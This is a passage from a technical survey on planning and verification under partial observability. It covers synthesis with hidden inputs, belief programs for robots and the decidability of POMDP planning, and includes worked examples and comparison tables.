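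Few designers could write a neural network's belief formation in this form. Such rules exist in principle, because a network with fixed memory has finitely many states, but a memory of only 64 numbers with 16 bits each has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible states. A negative result can still be useful for learned systems, because if no strategy that uses Ego's observations can reach the benchmark, no training will make a network with those sensors reach it in the design-time world. A positive result shows only that a suitable belief formation exists, and training may not find it.

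### Synthesis with hidden inputs

If designers don't need to know what Ego believes, they can search for a controller directly. In *synthesis under partial observability*, a program takes a goal in temporal logic and a list of inputs, some of them hidden from the controller, and searches for a controller that meets the goal whatever values the hidden inputs take.

*On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studies goals for tasks that end after finitely many steps. In one example, a controller sets an output o after seeing an input i, and there is a second input u. If u is on in the last step, o must have matched i at some point. If u is off, i or o must have been on at some point. A controller that sees both inputs can finish in one step. If u is hidden, the controller must meet both conditions. When i is off, that takes two steps, one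 with o off to match i and one with o on.

After each step, the method works out what the controller still has to achieve for every possible value of the hidden inputs and joins these requirements with "and". The joined formula serves as a belief state. If two formulas are logically equivalent in their basic structure, the program treats them as one state, which keeps the worst case doubly exponential. An earlier method by Lucas Tabajara and Moshe Vardi (2020) could need triply exponential space. The new program also solves the game while it builds the states, so it can stop as soon as it finds a winning strategy.

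Alon and colleagues compared their program with two earlier tools and gave each test 90 seconds. They divided the total running time of the faster earlier tool by that of their own program:

| Test family | Hidden inputs | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Coin game | part of the task | 126.6 |
| Moving target | part of the task | 27.65 |
| Private peek | part of the task | 126 |
| Chomp | random half | 4.81 |
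| Nim | random half | 32.1 |
| Two counters | random half | 915.84 |
| One counter | random half | 7,892.82 |

The program was between 1.17 and 16.54 times slower when it built all states before solving the game. Most of the improvement therefore came from how it builds and stores belief states. The tests were games and counting tasks, so they don't show how the program would handle traffic.

For an Ego blinded by glare, this method would correctly show that no controller can both avoid every collision and turn whenever Other is fast. But it can't represent an Ego that is convinced of something false, because the method's belief states account for every possible value of the hidden inputs. It could probably speed up the last part of Rakow's construction, where Ego picks beliefs without seeing all the facts, as long as the manoeuvre ends after finitely many steps.

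### Programs that test their own beliefs

A *belief program* is a program for controlling a robot whose conditions refer to the robot's degrees of belief, such as "repeat until you are certain that you are at the coffee". Belle and Levesque proposed such programs in 2015. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) examines whether another program can check a belief program's properties in advance.

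In one example, a robot at position 0 has to find coffee at position 2. It believes that it is equally likely to be at position 0 or 1. When it tries to move one unit east, it has an even chance of staying where it is. Its sensor detects coffee with probability 0.8 at position 2 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.1 at positions 1 and 3, but the robot believes that the sensor is never wrong. One property to check is whether the robot has a probability greater than 0.05 of becoming certain within two steps that it has reached the coffee.

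This case is small enough to work out by hand. The program first moves east, which takes the robot to position 1 with probability 0.5, and then uses the sensor. At position 1 the sensor gives a false alarm with probability 0.1, and at position 0 it never reports coffee. So the robot becomes certain with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which equals the threshold of 0.05 but does not exceed it. Whenever the robot becomes certain, it is wrong, because it is still one unit away from the coffee.

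Like Rakow's framework, belief programs can describe a system that misjudges its own sensor, and they also include probabilities. Liu and Lakemeyer call their result on the decidability of checking these programs' properties strongly negative, but they also identify a decidable case. According to *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024), checking such properties remains undecidable even when the rules for actions are context-free, which roughly means that an action has the same effect in every situation.

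### Planning without a time limit

Adding probabilities makes planning harder as well. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes the simplest case, in which a planner receives no observations and must find a sequence of actions that succeeds with more than a given probability. No program can always determine whether such a sequence exists, because there is no limit on how long it might have to be. Planning for a POMDP without a time limit includes this case, so it is undecidable too. The paper says that finding near-optimal plans is also undecidable when later rewards count for less. That seems too strong if rewards are bounded, because a planner can then ignore everything after some distant step and still get within any chosen margin of the optimum.

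Rakow's question is decidable because her worlds are finite and her goals require guaranteed success. The program only has to track which states fit Ego's history, and a finite world has finitely many sets of states. By contrast, probabilities can produce infinitely many different beliefs. For example, each further red reading from the 80 per cent sensor gives Ego a new probability that Other is fast.

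Some questions about a planner's strategies remain undecidable even when its memory is finite. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) explains that it is undecidable whether a strategy can reach its goal with at least a given probability, and whether strategies can bring that probability as close to 1 as desired. It is decidable whether a strategy can avoid bad states such as collisions. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows that the question about getting close to 1 becomes decidable if the memory is small, though it can still take very long to answer. *Revelations* (2024) instead restricts the POMDPs to a class for which temporal goals are decidable.

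A planner's guarantee can also be weaker. Xuan and Wang's tree search for the drone converges to the best strategy, but the proof doesn't show how good the strategy is after a given number of simulations.

None of these methods has shown that it can handle false beliefs and probabilities together on a problem as large as real traffic:

| Method | Can it represent false beliefs? | Result | Main limit |
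|---|---|---|---|
| Rakow's check | yes | yes or no, with a belief formation if yes | doubly exponential searches, repeated for each belief |
| Synthesis by Alon and colleagues | no | yes or no, with a controller if yes | doubly exponential in the worst case, but fast on many test games |
| Verification of belief programs | yes | whether a given program has a given property | undecidable except in special cases |
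| POMDP planning without a time limit | not if the planner's model is the true one | a strategy with the required chance of success | undecidable in general |
| Tree search by Xuan and Wang | not if the planner's model is the true one | a strategy that improves with more simulations | no guarantee after a fixed number of simulations |
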